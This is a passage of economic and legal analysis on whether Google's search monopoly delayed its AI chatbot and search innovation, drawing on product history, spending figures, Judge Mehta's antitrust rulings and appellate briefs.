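Google had working chatbots well before ChatGPT. In January 2020 its researchers described Meena, a model trained on public social media conversations. People judged whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79 percent on the two questions, compared with 56 percent for the best rival chatbot and 86 percent for humans. Google published the paper but offered no public demonstration, saying it still had work to do on safety and bias. In May 2021 it demonstrated a successor called LaMDA, and from August 2022 it let small groups of people try LaMDA in an app that allowed only a few kinds of conversation.

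The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of the engineers behind Meena, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed Google to release it. Executives refused because they thought it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Shazeer had also co-invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. CNBC reported that two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had much more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more cautiously.

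In December 2022, The New York Times suggested another reason, that chatbot answers could reduce clicks on Google's ads. Ads brought in more than 80 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2021.

These two reasons are hard to separate. A start-up loses little if its chatbot invents a fact, but Google could lose some of the trust that brings people to its search engine. Protecting its reputation is therefore partly a way to protect its existing profit, as the replacement effect predicts. But a large firm in a competitive market also has a reputation to protect, so monopoly did not necessarily cause Google's caution.

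### From Bard to AI Mode

Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot, Bard, and opened it to a group of testers. Microsoft announced a Bing chatbot built on an OpenAI model the next day. Google's advertisement for Bard included a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Bard opened to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

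Google changed the search page itself much more slowly. It had an internal effort called Project Magi to put generative AI into search, and it let volunteers try an early version in May 2023. AI Overviews reached all American users in May 2024. A language model reads the search results and writes a short summary, which appears above the links. Google shows a summary only when its systems predict that it will be accurate and add something to the page. Even so, in the first weeks some summaries repeated jokes from the web, including advice to put glue on pizza.

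AI Mode followed as an experiment in March 2025 and opened to all American users that May. It lets people ask the search engine follow-up questions in a conversation. Google had already renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini in February 2024, after the family of models it then ran on.

By 2026 Google was merging its AI search features. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described "one seamless search experience" across AI Overviews and AI Mode. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, concluded that both were becoming a single product with traditional search. Google also plans to add agents that carry out tasks for the user, and to work out later how to make money from them.

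After ChatGPT's launch, Google took under four months to release a chatbot, almost eighteen to show AI summaries to all American searchers, and about thirty to give them AI Mode. It moved fastest with the product that had no ad revenue to lose, as one would expect from the replacement effect. The slower changes to search could also reflect caution, because a new chatbot can make mistakes in front of people who are trying it out, while a search page has to work for billions of queries a day. Even after a year of testing, the AI summaries suggested putting glue in pizza sauce.

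Running the models was also expensive. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Google could afford that expense for a new app long before it could for most of its searches.

### Had Google been holding back?

For almost three years, Google had a chatbot that impressed its own testers but didn't release it. It then released one to the public within four months of a rival's success. The science changed little in those four months, but now another company had the users. The response resembled Google's Go Big in Europe programme on a far larger scale, and Judge Mehta made an exception for Bard when he ruled on Google's own innovation.

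The order of events also fits Reinganum's model. An outsider with no search profits to protect was first to market with a product that might make ordinary search much less valuable, and it used a design that Google had invented and published.

But there is good evidence that the technology wasn't ready much earlier. Google's researchers reported in January 2022 that LaMDA still did worse than people on safety and on making claims that a source could confirm. Meta, which had no search business to defend, opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, to little effect. In November, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days because it made up convincing nonsense. A Google chatbot released before late 2022 might well have failed too.

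The behaviour of Google's rivals in search is even stronger evidence that the replacement effect was not the main reason for delay, since firms with little to lose should have moved well before Google did. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and held an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model from 2020. Bing was so far behind that Microsoft could gain a great deal at almost no risk, yet it waited until February 2023 to add a chatbot. The start-up Neeva, which had no advertising revenue to protect, added AI-written answers only in January 2023. Perplexity, which now describes its product as an "answer machine," launched in December 2022.

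Microsoft's delay could be a result of weak competition, since Google's contracts limited how much a better Bing could gain. But that argument doesn't apply to venture-backed start-ups, which moved at about the same time.

Most plausibly, the technology determined roughly when the industry moved, and Google's position helps explain why it wasn't first. Google had the transformer, the data and a head start of perhaps a year or two in conversational AI, which it gave up. The chronology doesn't show how much of that was due to monopoly and how much to ordinary caution in a company with a billion users.

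### What Google and its peers spent

Spending is a better comparison, because the other large technology firms had no search monopoly. The figures below come from the companies' annual reports. Microsoft's fiscal years end in June, and capital expenditure means purchases of property and equipment. Amazon is missing from the research figures because it reports research together with the cost of running its computers.

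| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital expenditure** | | | | | |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 190% |
| Microsoft | 23.9 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 64.6 | 170% |
| Meta | 31.4 | 27.3 | 37.3 | 69.7 | 122% |
| Amazon | 63.6 | 52.7 | 83.0 | 131.8 | 107% |
| **Research and development** | | | | | |
| Alphabet | 39.5 | 45.4 | 49.3 | 61.1 | 55% |
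| Microsoft | 24.5 | 27.2 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 33% |
| Meta | 35.3 | 38.5 | 43.9 | 57.4 | 63% |

Alphabet's research spending grew at about the same rate before and after ChatGPT. It rose by 52 percent in the three years before, from $26.0 billion in 2019, and by 55 percent in the three years after. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion for the first time in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), so research spending was about 15 percent of revenue, within the range of the years before ChatGPT.

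A firm's total research spending can stay steady while its purpose changes. Alphabet (2026) reports its shared AI research in a separate line with some other central costs. That line rose 78 percent, from $3.0 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while total revenue grew 22 percent. A firm can also respond strongly to a threat by moving its best people to AI, without spending much more on research overall.

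Alphabet's capital expenditure barely changed in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, while Microsoft's rose by 18 percent and Meta and Amazon cut theirs. In 2024, capital expenditure rose by 63 percent at Alphabet, 58 percent at Microsoft, 57 percent at Amazon and 37 percent at Meta. Alphabet raised its plan for 2025 to between $91 billion and $93 billion (Reuters, *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand*, 2025), and it spent about that.

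Alphabet's quarterly capital spending kept rising in 2026, reaching $51.4 billion in the third quarter, up from $24.0 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, slightly more than double the amount in the same months of 2025. Alphabet plans to spend $195 billion to $205 billion for the full year, so it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion by the end of December.

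All four companies' capital spending at least doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a company didn't need a threatened search monopoly to join the boom. Meta is the clearest case, because it has no sizable search engine and no cloud business that rents out computers, yet its capital spending rose by 87 percent in 2025 alone. On this evidence, a firm much like Google but without its search lead would also have spent heavily on AI.

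Alphabet's capital spending still grew the fastest of the four, whereas from 2019 to 2022 it had grown the slowest, by 34 percent against 72 percent at Microsoft, 108 percent at Meta and 277 percent at Amazon. This change would be expected if Google had been coasting until a rival appeared. But in those earlier years Amazon was building warehouses for the pandemic and Meta was building for social media and virtual reality, so their spending is a poor guide to what Alphabet should have spent. ChatGPT also affected the other three companies. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI, so comparing Google with Microsoft means comparing a company facing a new competitor with one that helped fund that competitor.

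Much of the spending isn't for search. Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other companies, brought in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 103 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet also now sells its own AI chips as complete systems. The same data centre may serve both AI Overviews and a bank's software, and Alphabet doesn't publish how it divides the cost. The spending figures therefore cover its investment in AI in general, and we can't tell from them how hard it worked to improve search.

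Schumpeter thought large firms could innovate because their profits paid for it. Alphabet fitted that description until recently, but by the third quarter of 2026 it no longer quite did. Its capital spending that quarter was 121 percent of the cash its businesses generated and $12.2 billion more than the operating profit of the division that includes Search and YouTube. It also sold $28.7 billion of new notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Investors were just as willing to fund challengers. Judge Mehta noted in 2025 that OpenAI had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Monopoly profit therefore gave Google less of a financial advantage than Schumpeter would have expected.

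### What the court found about chatbots as competitors

Judge Mehta's 2024 ruling against Google came out almost two years after ChatGPT, but its 286 pages named ChatGPT only twice and OpenAI not at all, according to *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* (Lima-Strong, 2025). His remedies opinion a year later named ChatGPT 28 times.

Witnesses from Google and OpenAI told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the uses of search engines and chatbots overlap. People look things up with both. They also use chatbots to write code, make pictures and get help with homework, and they use search engines to reach particular websites, which accounts for nearly 12 percent of Google's queries. Judge Mehta concluded that both have the capacity "to fulfill a broad array of informational needs," and that this makes chatbots a potential threat to Google's dominance in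 search. He also found that chatbots weren't yet close to replacing search engines and that nobody had taken market share from Google.

Judge Amit Mehta found that the chatbot business had the competition that search had lacked. Several companies had entered within months of each other, and Google's witness Eli Collins called it "the most competitive market I've ever worked in." Google's models had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy or other technical tests. Google had an incentive to emphasise the competition because it strengthened the case for lighter remedies, but the usage figures support the claim.

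Google estimated that in March 2025 ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day, Meta AI more than 200 million, Gemini about 140 million, Grok 75 million, DeepSeek 50 million and Perplexity 30 million. By these estimates, Gemini had roughly 8 percent of the total, close to Bing's share of American search. OpenAI estimated that in the United States in December 2024, ChatGPT had about 85 percent and Gemini about 7 percent.

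Google's search monopoly evidently didn't give it an early lead in chatbots. The plaintiffs feared that Google's search data would let it dominate that market too, but Mehta found no evidence that Gemini's answers were better because Google had more data about how people search. He took this as a reason for restraint.

Google's search lead did give it some control over search results, which rival chatbots need. On its own, a language model can't report events that happened after its training, and it sometimes makes up facts. Developers reduce both problems by grounding, in which the chatbot sends a query to a search engine, reads the results and bases its answer on them, so the quality of the answer depends on the quality of the results. OpenAI had trouble with the results from its outside search providers and asked Google for a partnership, but Google refused. OpenAI then began building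 its own index. Google did agree to supply Meta. It is hard to say whether a refusal like this slowed the whole field, since OpenAI's product grew faster than Google's without Google's help. But a chatbot company starting today with less money than OpenAI might not manage the same.

Mehta's remedies therefore cover Gemini and AI companies as well as search engines. Concern about Gemini has some basis, because Google already had a worldwide agreement with Samsung, begun in January 2025, to promote the Gemini app. Rivals also had deals. Apple built ChatGPT into its devices in December 2024, and Motorola agreed to install Perplexity on new phones, though not on the home screen.

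Mulholland, Google's vice president for regulatory affairs, has since cited "intense competition" from established firms and well-funded start-ups as a reason to overturn the ruling. That describes the market in 2026 better than the one in the complaint. ChatGPT launched in 2022, long after the conduct at issue began, so it can't have constrained Google in 2015.

### Are people searching less?

The usual market share figures don't measure competition from chatbots, because they compare search engines only with each other. StatCounter, which counts visits that search engines send to websites, put Google's worldwide share slightly below 90 percent in the last three months of 2024, for the first time since 2015. Someone who asks ChatGPT instead of Google doesn't appear in those figures. Neither does someone who reads an AI Overview and clicks on nothing, so the method may now undercount Google.

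Google said in March 2025 that people made more than 5 trillion searches a year, or almost 14 billion a day. ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day that month, equal to about 9 percent of Google's volume. Many were requests to write or edit something, so the share that could have replaced Google searches was smaller. Chatbot use has grown a great deal since then.

The evidence on whether chatbots have taken searches from Google is mixed. Apple's Eddy Cue told the court that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, and he blamed chatbots. Google answered that its total searches from Apple devices were still rising. Both statements can be true, because people can search Google through its own app instead of Safari. Google also tracks how often chatbots replace its searches, and a Google executive testified in 2025 that Gemini wasn't diverting many.

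Google says AI has increased searching. American queries rose by 1.5 to 2 percent after AI Overviews arrived, according to Elizabeth Reid, who runs search, and people who used the feature said they were more satisfied with their results. In October 2026 Pichai said that queries were growing faster than at any time in five years, but Alphabet didn't publish the rate. Query counts are also harder to compare over time, because AI Mode queries are about three times as long as ordinary ones, Kanchwala reports in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. One long question may replace three short ones, while a conversation may add follow-ups that nobody would have typed into a search box.

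Chatbots have not shrunk Google's search business, but its growth slowed during 2026. Search revenue reached $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $49.4 billion in the same quarter of 2024 (Axios, *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products*, 2024). Annual growth fell from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10 percent after the third-quarter results, and TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) attributed the drop to Alphabet's difficulty making money from AI search.

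According to the quarterly filing, reported by Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, people clicked on 8 percent more ads than a year before, and the average click cost advertisers 4 percent more. Together, these increases account for nearly all of the 12 percent growth in revenue (1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123). Clicks grew by 11 percent over the first nine months, so click growth was slowing at the same time as Pichai said query growth was speeding up.

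If queries grew by more than 8 percent, the average search now leads to fewer ad clicks than it did a year ago. Google's AI answers would then resemble the feature in the earlier example, which gives better answers but lowers earnings per query, and which a dominant engine adopts mainly for fear that a rival will offer it first. The comparison is rough, because the click figures also cover ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play Store, and because Google may find better ways to place ads in AI answers, as it did on phones. But if Google has accepted lower earnings per search, users got a better product because a competitor forced Google to offer it.

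At the remedies hearing, Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of the Gemini app, described wanting to send shoppers from Gemini, which then had no ads, back to Search, which had them. Chatbots took few commercial queries in 2025, but Pichai told the court that "nothing" fundamental separates these queries from others and that chatbots would come to answer more of them. Commercial queries are a fifth of the total, and their ads fund the rest, so Google hasn't yet faced the part of the threat that could cost it the most money.

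### Spending the most and ranking third

Google's chatbot did catch up in users. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Gemini passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, up from about 650 million a year before. OpenAI already counted 800 million weekly users in October 2025, which is a stricter measure because someone who opens an app once a month is counted in only one week of the month. Gemini also comes installed on some Android phones, so its growth reflects distribution as well as quality. The evidence on search has the same problem.

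Google's models have led at times. On Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* in February 2026, Google said it was ahead on several leaderboards run by LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Its Gemini 4 Carbon model topped one AI index as late as October. By mid-November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A Google witness had described the same pattern to Mehta in 2025, saying that each leader was only a little better than the last and soon lost its place.

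Anthropic and OpenAI had no profitable monopoly to fund them, and both raised money from investors who expected them to win customers. Google was one of those investors and owns a stake in Anthropic. An incumbent that can't be sure of building the best new product can still buy a share in a company that does, and Google can profit from its share without improving Search.

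## How could the effect of monopoly on Google's innovation be isolated?

Economists usually isolate the effect of monopoly by comparing many firms, or by finding an event that changed competition for some firms and left others alone. Both methods are difficult to apply to Google because there is no similar company that had to compete with an equal in search. Microsoft is the obvious comparison, but Google's contracts were discouraging Microsoft's investment in the same years, so Bing's record doesn't show what an unaffected search company would have done.

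Competition in search also barely changed for a long time. Google faced almost none for a decade, so we can't learn from those years how it responds to strong competition.

Many other things changed together in that decade. People moved from computers to phones, advertisers moved their budgets online, and neural networks made better rankings possible. Google also grew, and the same improvement is worth more to an engine with more queries and more expensive ads. If search improved faster after 2015, the cause could be RankBrain and BERT rather than competition. If it improved more slowly, Google's engineers may have already used up the easy ideas.

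Google's spending doesn't isolate the effect of monopoly either, because its research and data centres serve many products. PPC Land's *Google faces bipartisan brief urging tougher remedy* (2026) reports that two technology policy specialists, Joel Thayer and Asad Ramzanali, told the appeals court in August that generative AI can't restrain Google's search monopoly, because monopoly profits funded the AI. They meant this as a criticism, but Schumpeter would have counted the same spending in monopoly's favour. An economist would have to work out how much of Google's AI spending came from having monopoly profits and how much from the fear of losing them, and Alphabet's accounts don't separate the two.

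### When improvements cross borders

The effect of monopoly is hard to isolate by comparing countries where Google faces stronger and weaker rivals, because Google ships most improvements worldwide. BERT, for example, went from American queries to more than 70 languages in about two months. If competition in one country pushes Google to invent something, users in the comparison countries soon get it too.

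Suppose regulators open up search in one group of countries. Economists then use difference-in-differences to compare search quality, measured by the IS score, in those countries and the rest.

| Invented figures: IS points gained per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with new competition | 1.2 | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| Other countries | 1.1 | 1.5 | +0.4 |

The estimated effect of competition is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a year. Suppose the other countries also got half of the gain from competition. The comparison subtracts that half, so the estimate of 0.2 is only half of the true effect, which is 0.4. Without the new competition, both groups would have sped up by 0.2.

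If a share s of the gain spills over, the true effect is the estimate divided by (1 − s). That gives 0.27 if a quarter spills over and 0.6 if two thirds does. The true effect can't exceed 0.6, the entire rise in the countries with new competition, unless Google's progress would otherwise have slowed. If everything spilled over, the estimate would be zero however much competition had mattered.

The comparison can also overstate the effect of competition. Suppose nothing spills over, but Google takes engineers off projects for the other countries, which sets those countries back 0.1 points a year. The comparison still gives 0.2, although the countries with new competition gained only 0.1. If the two groups have equally many users, Google's users as a whole gained nothing. The court record mentions extra engineers for Go Big in Europe, and using that programme as a test would require knowing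 what those engineers had been working on before.

Economists could reduce the problem by studying only improvements that are useful in a single market, such as local sports results or better handling of Korean grammar. But they would learn very little about inventions like the transformer.

### Countries with strong local engines

Google has competed with Yandex in Russia, Naver in South Korea, Seznam in Czechia and Yahoo in Japan. The plaintiffs argued at trial that Google worked harder where such rivals were strong. The Department of Justice cited testimony from Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, that Google invests "much more" in Russia and South Korea than in other markets. Microsoft stood to gain from the case, and the public version of the filing redacts the details from Google's own document on the subject.

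Even if Parakhin is right, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of monopoly. Local engines tend to survive where the language or the local web made Google's results weak, so Google had more catching up to do there, and catching up is easier than breaking new ground. Google was also the challenger in those countries. Its extra effort fits Arrow's theory but doesn't show how much harder Google would work in the United States if a rival threatened its existing lead.

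A sudden change within one country would be more useful, and Russia had one in 2017, when a choice screen cut Google's share on mobile devices. An economist with Google's internal scores could check whether its Russian results then improved faster than its results in a language like Polish, where nothing comparable happened. The test would have to stop in March 2022, when Google suspended ad sales in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, but almost five years is long enough to see a difference in local quality. This looks like the best of the country comparisons, though it can't measure the effect on anything Google shipped everywhere.

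In Czechia, by contrast, the local rival Seznam once led Google but has since lost most of the market. If Google slowed its improvements as Seznam weakened, that would suggest competition had been driving them. But Seznam may have weakened because Google improved, so the two trends can't show which caused the other.

### Google's discounts in Japan

The Japanese evidence is unusual because Google recorded its reasons. Around 2010, Yahoo Japan was a serious competitor for search advertising. Google responded with a programme called JIP (Japan Incentive Program) Search, which in effect gave discounts to advertising agencies. Google's search revenue in Japan passed Yahoo's in 2014, and Google then began shrinking the programme. By 2020 it was planning to end it. Google wrote in an internal document that it had "less reason to have JIP Search from the competition perspective." It also considered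 bringing the programme to the United States, where it had no rival of that kind, but did not do so.

This is good evidence that competition affected how Google treated its customers. The discounts appeared when a rival was strong and shrank when it weakened, and Google gave competition as a reason. Go Big in Europe shows only the first half of this pattern. The plaintiffs selected the documents, but the quoted sentence would be hard to read in Google's favor.

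However, a discount provides almost no evidence about innovation, because it moves money from Google to an agency without requiring anyone to invent anything. Prices and innovation can also respond differently to the same rival. In Goettler and Gordon's simulation of the processor industry, removing AMD raised prices by about half and slightly sped up innovation. A researcher who saw only Intel's discounts might have concluded that AMD was speeding up innovation too.

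Yahoo Japan announced in 2010 that it would use Google's search engine and ad-serving technology, so the two companies kept competing for advertisers while showing users much the same results. Google therefore faced little competition from Yahoo Japan on the quality of results. If Google's Japanese results improved no faster than its results elsewhere during these years, that wouldn't show that competition over quality has no effect.

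Google earned less per search in Japan than in the United States or Britain. One Google employee attributed this partly to advertisers splitting their budgets between Google and Yahoo, but doubted that Japan could be fairly compared with countries that had no such rival.

### Desktop against mobile, and one kind of query against another

Bing is a closer rival to Google on computers than on phones. If this competition makes Google work harder, its search results should have improved faster on computers than on phones.

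Users were moving to phones, so Google had good reason to put its engineers there whatever Bing did. A simple comparison of phones and desktops would therefore probably show faster progress on phones, where competition was weaker. The same index and most of the same ranking systems also serve both kinds of device, so improvements made for one can spill over to the other.

Speed might give a cleaner test than quality because Google can measure delays on computers and phones separately. If delays on computers fell relative to those on phones after Project Folly, Google's 2017 response to Bing's faster results, that would suggest that competition from Bing caused the improvement. Some of the delay arises in data centres that serve both kinds of device, so even a real effect might look small.

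Comparing how much Google's results improved for different kinds of query avoids the confounding effect of the move to phones. Google told the appeals court that its users leave Search for specialised sites more often than for Bing. Shoppers can go straight to Amazon and travellers to Expedia, but people with a question about Roman history may have no strong alternative. If Google is right that these sites compete with it, shopping and travel results should have improved the most.

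Google might have improved its shopping results even without competition from Amazon, because shopping queries bring in the ad revenue. A fairer comparison would use only queries that advertisers pay a lot for. These include searches for local lawyers, which no site dominates as Amazon dominates shopping. Economists would still have to judge quality in the same way for both kinds of search, though what makes results good can differ greatly between lawyers and shoes.

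The arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 allows a comparison over time. Chatbots compete for questions that need an explanation but hardly for searches that only look for a particular website. If competition spurs innovation, Google should since have improved its explanations much more than its handling of website searches. It surely did, but language models are also far better at explaining things than the older technology was, so Google's explanations would have improved even without the threat. Of all the comparisons, this one has the sharpest change in competition, but it also makes the effect of competition hardest to separate from that of technology.

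### A structural model of search

A structural model could isolate the effect of monopoly without a second Google for comparison. The field experiment by Allcott and colleagues already provides one part of such a model, a description of how desktop users choose between Google and Bing. Their simulations hold the quality of both engines fixed, so the model would also need to describe how much an engine improves for each dollar spent and how Google decides what to spend.

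Google has much of the data for this, including its yearly IS gains and the 2020 experiment that estimated how much revenue it loses when results get worse. The hard part is how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Suppose that spending x dollars in a year improves quality by

g = k·x^α

where k measures how productive the engineers are and α is between 0 and 1, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If each point of quality is worth b dollars, Google chooses x to make b·g − x as large as possible. Working this through, the best yearly gain is proportional to b^(α/(1−α)).

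Suppose a strong rival would triple b, because users could easily leave. If α is one half, the exponent is 1, and Google improves three times as fast. If α is one quarter, the exponent is one third, and Google improves only 44 percent faster. Both values are plausible. To estimate α, an economist would need to see Google's spending on search change for a reason other than better technology. Go Big in Europe might provide such a change, if Google disclosed what it spent and how the features changed its scores. A structural model therefore can't replace the comparisons between countries, because it depends on at least one of them succeeding.

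The model would also have to specify Google's rivals. *A Market Design Framework for Antitrust Causation in the Google Search Case* (Abrams, 2025) uses the economics of bidding for default contracts to develop a standard for what would have happened without Google's conduct. Knowing who would have won the Safari default would be an advance, but it would not establish how good the winner would have become after ten years of Safari's queries. And nobody fitting such a model to data from the 2010s would have included OpenAI, which was then a research company with no search engine.

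### Before and after a new rival or a court order

Google's records allow a comparison of its innovation before and after Microsoft launched Bing in 2009. The head of search ranking, Amit Singhal, told engineers that Bing was a "serious competitive threat", and Google declared a "Precision Code Orange." Google also redesigned its search page, which slightly reduced its revenue. Six months later, the chief executive reported to the board that "competition is good for Google, really!" and that the rate of quality improvements was up significantly.

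Here Google itself credited a search rival with making Google's results improve faster, when Google already had about 80 percent of American queries, so this is better evidence on its own incentives than anything from Russia or Japan. But there is no comparison group, and executives like to give boards good news. Google also told staff in an internal presentation from the same period that it had "many more innovations sitting in the search quality area" and that they should get them out. Some of the speed-up therefore came from releasing finished work sooner. Users benefit from getting an improvement a year early, but they gain less than from one that nobody would otherwise have made.

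Judge Mehta's order, which runs until 2031, will provide another comparison. The court's findings concern the American market, so other countries are the natural comparison group. Economists could track the IS scores of Google, Bing and any new engine in the United States and abroad.

Several things will make the order's effect on innovation hard to isolate. The order combined a ban on exclusive contracts with data sharing and syndication, so nobody will be able to separate their effects. Google could anticipate the order from August 2024, when it lost the first ruling, and may have changed its behaviour then. The order also came during the AI boom, which is changing search everywhere.

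The biggest difficulty is that the remedies order may not change competition much, because Google can still pay for defaults. If Google's pace of innovation stays the same, the reason could be that competition doesn't affect it or that competition never increased. Researchers would first have to show that rivals were winning defaults and queries. The eight scholars who proposed Pay for Half pointed out in August that Google still had a monopoly share of search a year after the remedies decision.

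Their proposal would create a true experiment, with manufacturers assigning defaults to devices at random. People with identical phones would start with different engines, and differences in their behaviour would show how defaults affect users. The experiment wouldn't show how competition affects Google's effort, because any improvement Google made would reach every phone that used its engine. It could at most show whether a rival engine that suddenly gets millions more queries improves faster than before.

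The *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* lists the data the technical committee would need to supervise the plan, including contracts and payments, how many people use each default, the steps users take to switch, and any prompts Google shows them. Nothing on the list measures the quality of any engine's search results. If the court wants to know in 2031 whether its order improved search, the committee should start collecting quality scores now, using the same raters and queries for every engine. That would cost little, and nobody can later rate the results people saw in 2026.

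### The missing comparison in court

There is no second Google to show what would have happened without its contracts, so the appeal is partly about who should bear that uncertainty. Mehta held Google liable because the contracts "reasonably appear capable" of contributing significantly to its monopoly. The phrase comes from the same appeals court's 2001 ruling against Microsoft, which had obstructed the Netscape browser before it could threaten Windows. The judges called the test "edentulous", meaning toothless, but kept it weak because the earlier a monopolist crushes a rival, the harder it is to prove what the rival would have become. Requiring plaintiffs to reconstruct the market that would otherwise have existed, they wrote, would "only encourage monopolists to take more and earlier anticompetitive action."

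Google says Mehta used this test for the wrong purpose. In 2001 the judges first decided that Microsoft's conduct was not competition on the merits, then used the weak test to connect that conduct to its monopoly. Google argues that the test can't determine whether conduct is competition on the merits, because a better product or a lower price can also preserve a monopoly. It adds that the test suits young rivals whose futures can't be known, whereas Bing and Yahoo were mature products and a decade of negotiations showed what Apple and Mozilla wanted.

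The U.S. Department of Justice replies that Mehta did separately find that Google had kept its position by means other than competition on the merits. It also points out that the 2001 ruling applied the test to established rivals as well as new ones. The wording of that ruling favors the department on this second point.

Fifteen scholars who support Google argue for a stricter rule in the International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026). They call the 2001 test a narrow exception and say that *Rambus v. FTC* (2008) states the general rule. Rambus, a designer of memory chips, had hidden its patents from an industry body that was choosing a technical standard. The appeals court ruled for Rambus because the Federal Trade Commission hadn't shown that the body would have chosen a different technology if it had known about them. By the same reasoning,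 the scholars say, the plaintiffs should have to show that Apple or its users would have chosen differently without Google's contracts. They note that the plaintiffs' economist, Michael Whinston, agreed at trial that competitive effects are "ideally examined relative to a but-for world."

The department answers that Rambus's silence at most raised a price, whereas Google's contracts kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve. The scholars also cite the plaintiffs' analysis of choice screens, which they say estimated the effect of removing the defaults at under 1 percent. That figure, like Apple's preference for Google, reflects the rivals as they are after a decade of the contracts.

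Another group filed a brief in support of neither party, though its argument mostly helps Google. Berkeley Policy Institute's *Amicus Brief to D.C. Circuit Court in United States v. Google* (2026) lists the economist David Teece as an author. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Brief of Economists and Legal Scholars to D.C. Circuit* objects to Mehta's view that reconstructing the market would be an "intractable" problem. The signatories say economists do this all the time and don't need exact answers, just as people don't need a perfect forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella. They recommend using historical episodes, natural experiments, field experiments, simulations and evidence of what customers choose. In the government's recent case against Meta, the judge relied heavily on an experiment that tracked how several thousand people spent their time when some apps became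 more costly to use. Economists in that case also studied India's ban on TikTok and a 2021 outage of Meta's services.

They are right that such methods are practical, as Allcott and colleagues have since shown for search. But the Meta examples all measure how users move between existing products over days or months. The harm Mehta found grows over ten years, through products that nobody built. None of the listed methods has measured this harm for any search engine.

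*Pay for Half*, by eight scholars on the plaintiffs' side, stays within this limit. It claims only that economics can predict the direction of change, for example that lower barriers will bring more entry. That claim is fair for entry but doesn't carry over to Google's own innovation, because Schumpeter's and Arrow's theories predict different directions. More than 40 professors of law, economics and business, including Florian Ederer, who co-wrote the study on killer acquisitions, also backed the plaintiffs. They asked the court to uphold the judgment and order stronger remedies, according to MLex's *Professors back strong remedies against Google in US DOJ, states' antitrust case* (2026).

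Google's best argument concerns those remedies. Mehta himself said that the remedies stage calls for a stricter test of causation. He rejected the plaintiffs' estimate of how much share would have moved to rivals as too speculative, and then relied on how confident he was that the contracts had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly. Google replies that this confidence doesn't show how large the contracts' effect was. A judge who is 80 percent sure that the contracts captured 5 percent of the market should order different remedies from one who is 80 percent sure that they captured 45 percent.

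*Pay for Half* assumes that Google would have had one more competitor, which it describes as a conservative assumption. But it also assumes that this competitor would have grown to about Google's size, and Google disputes that more than any other part of the hypothetical history.
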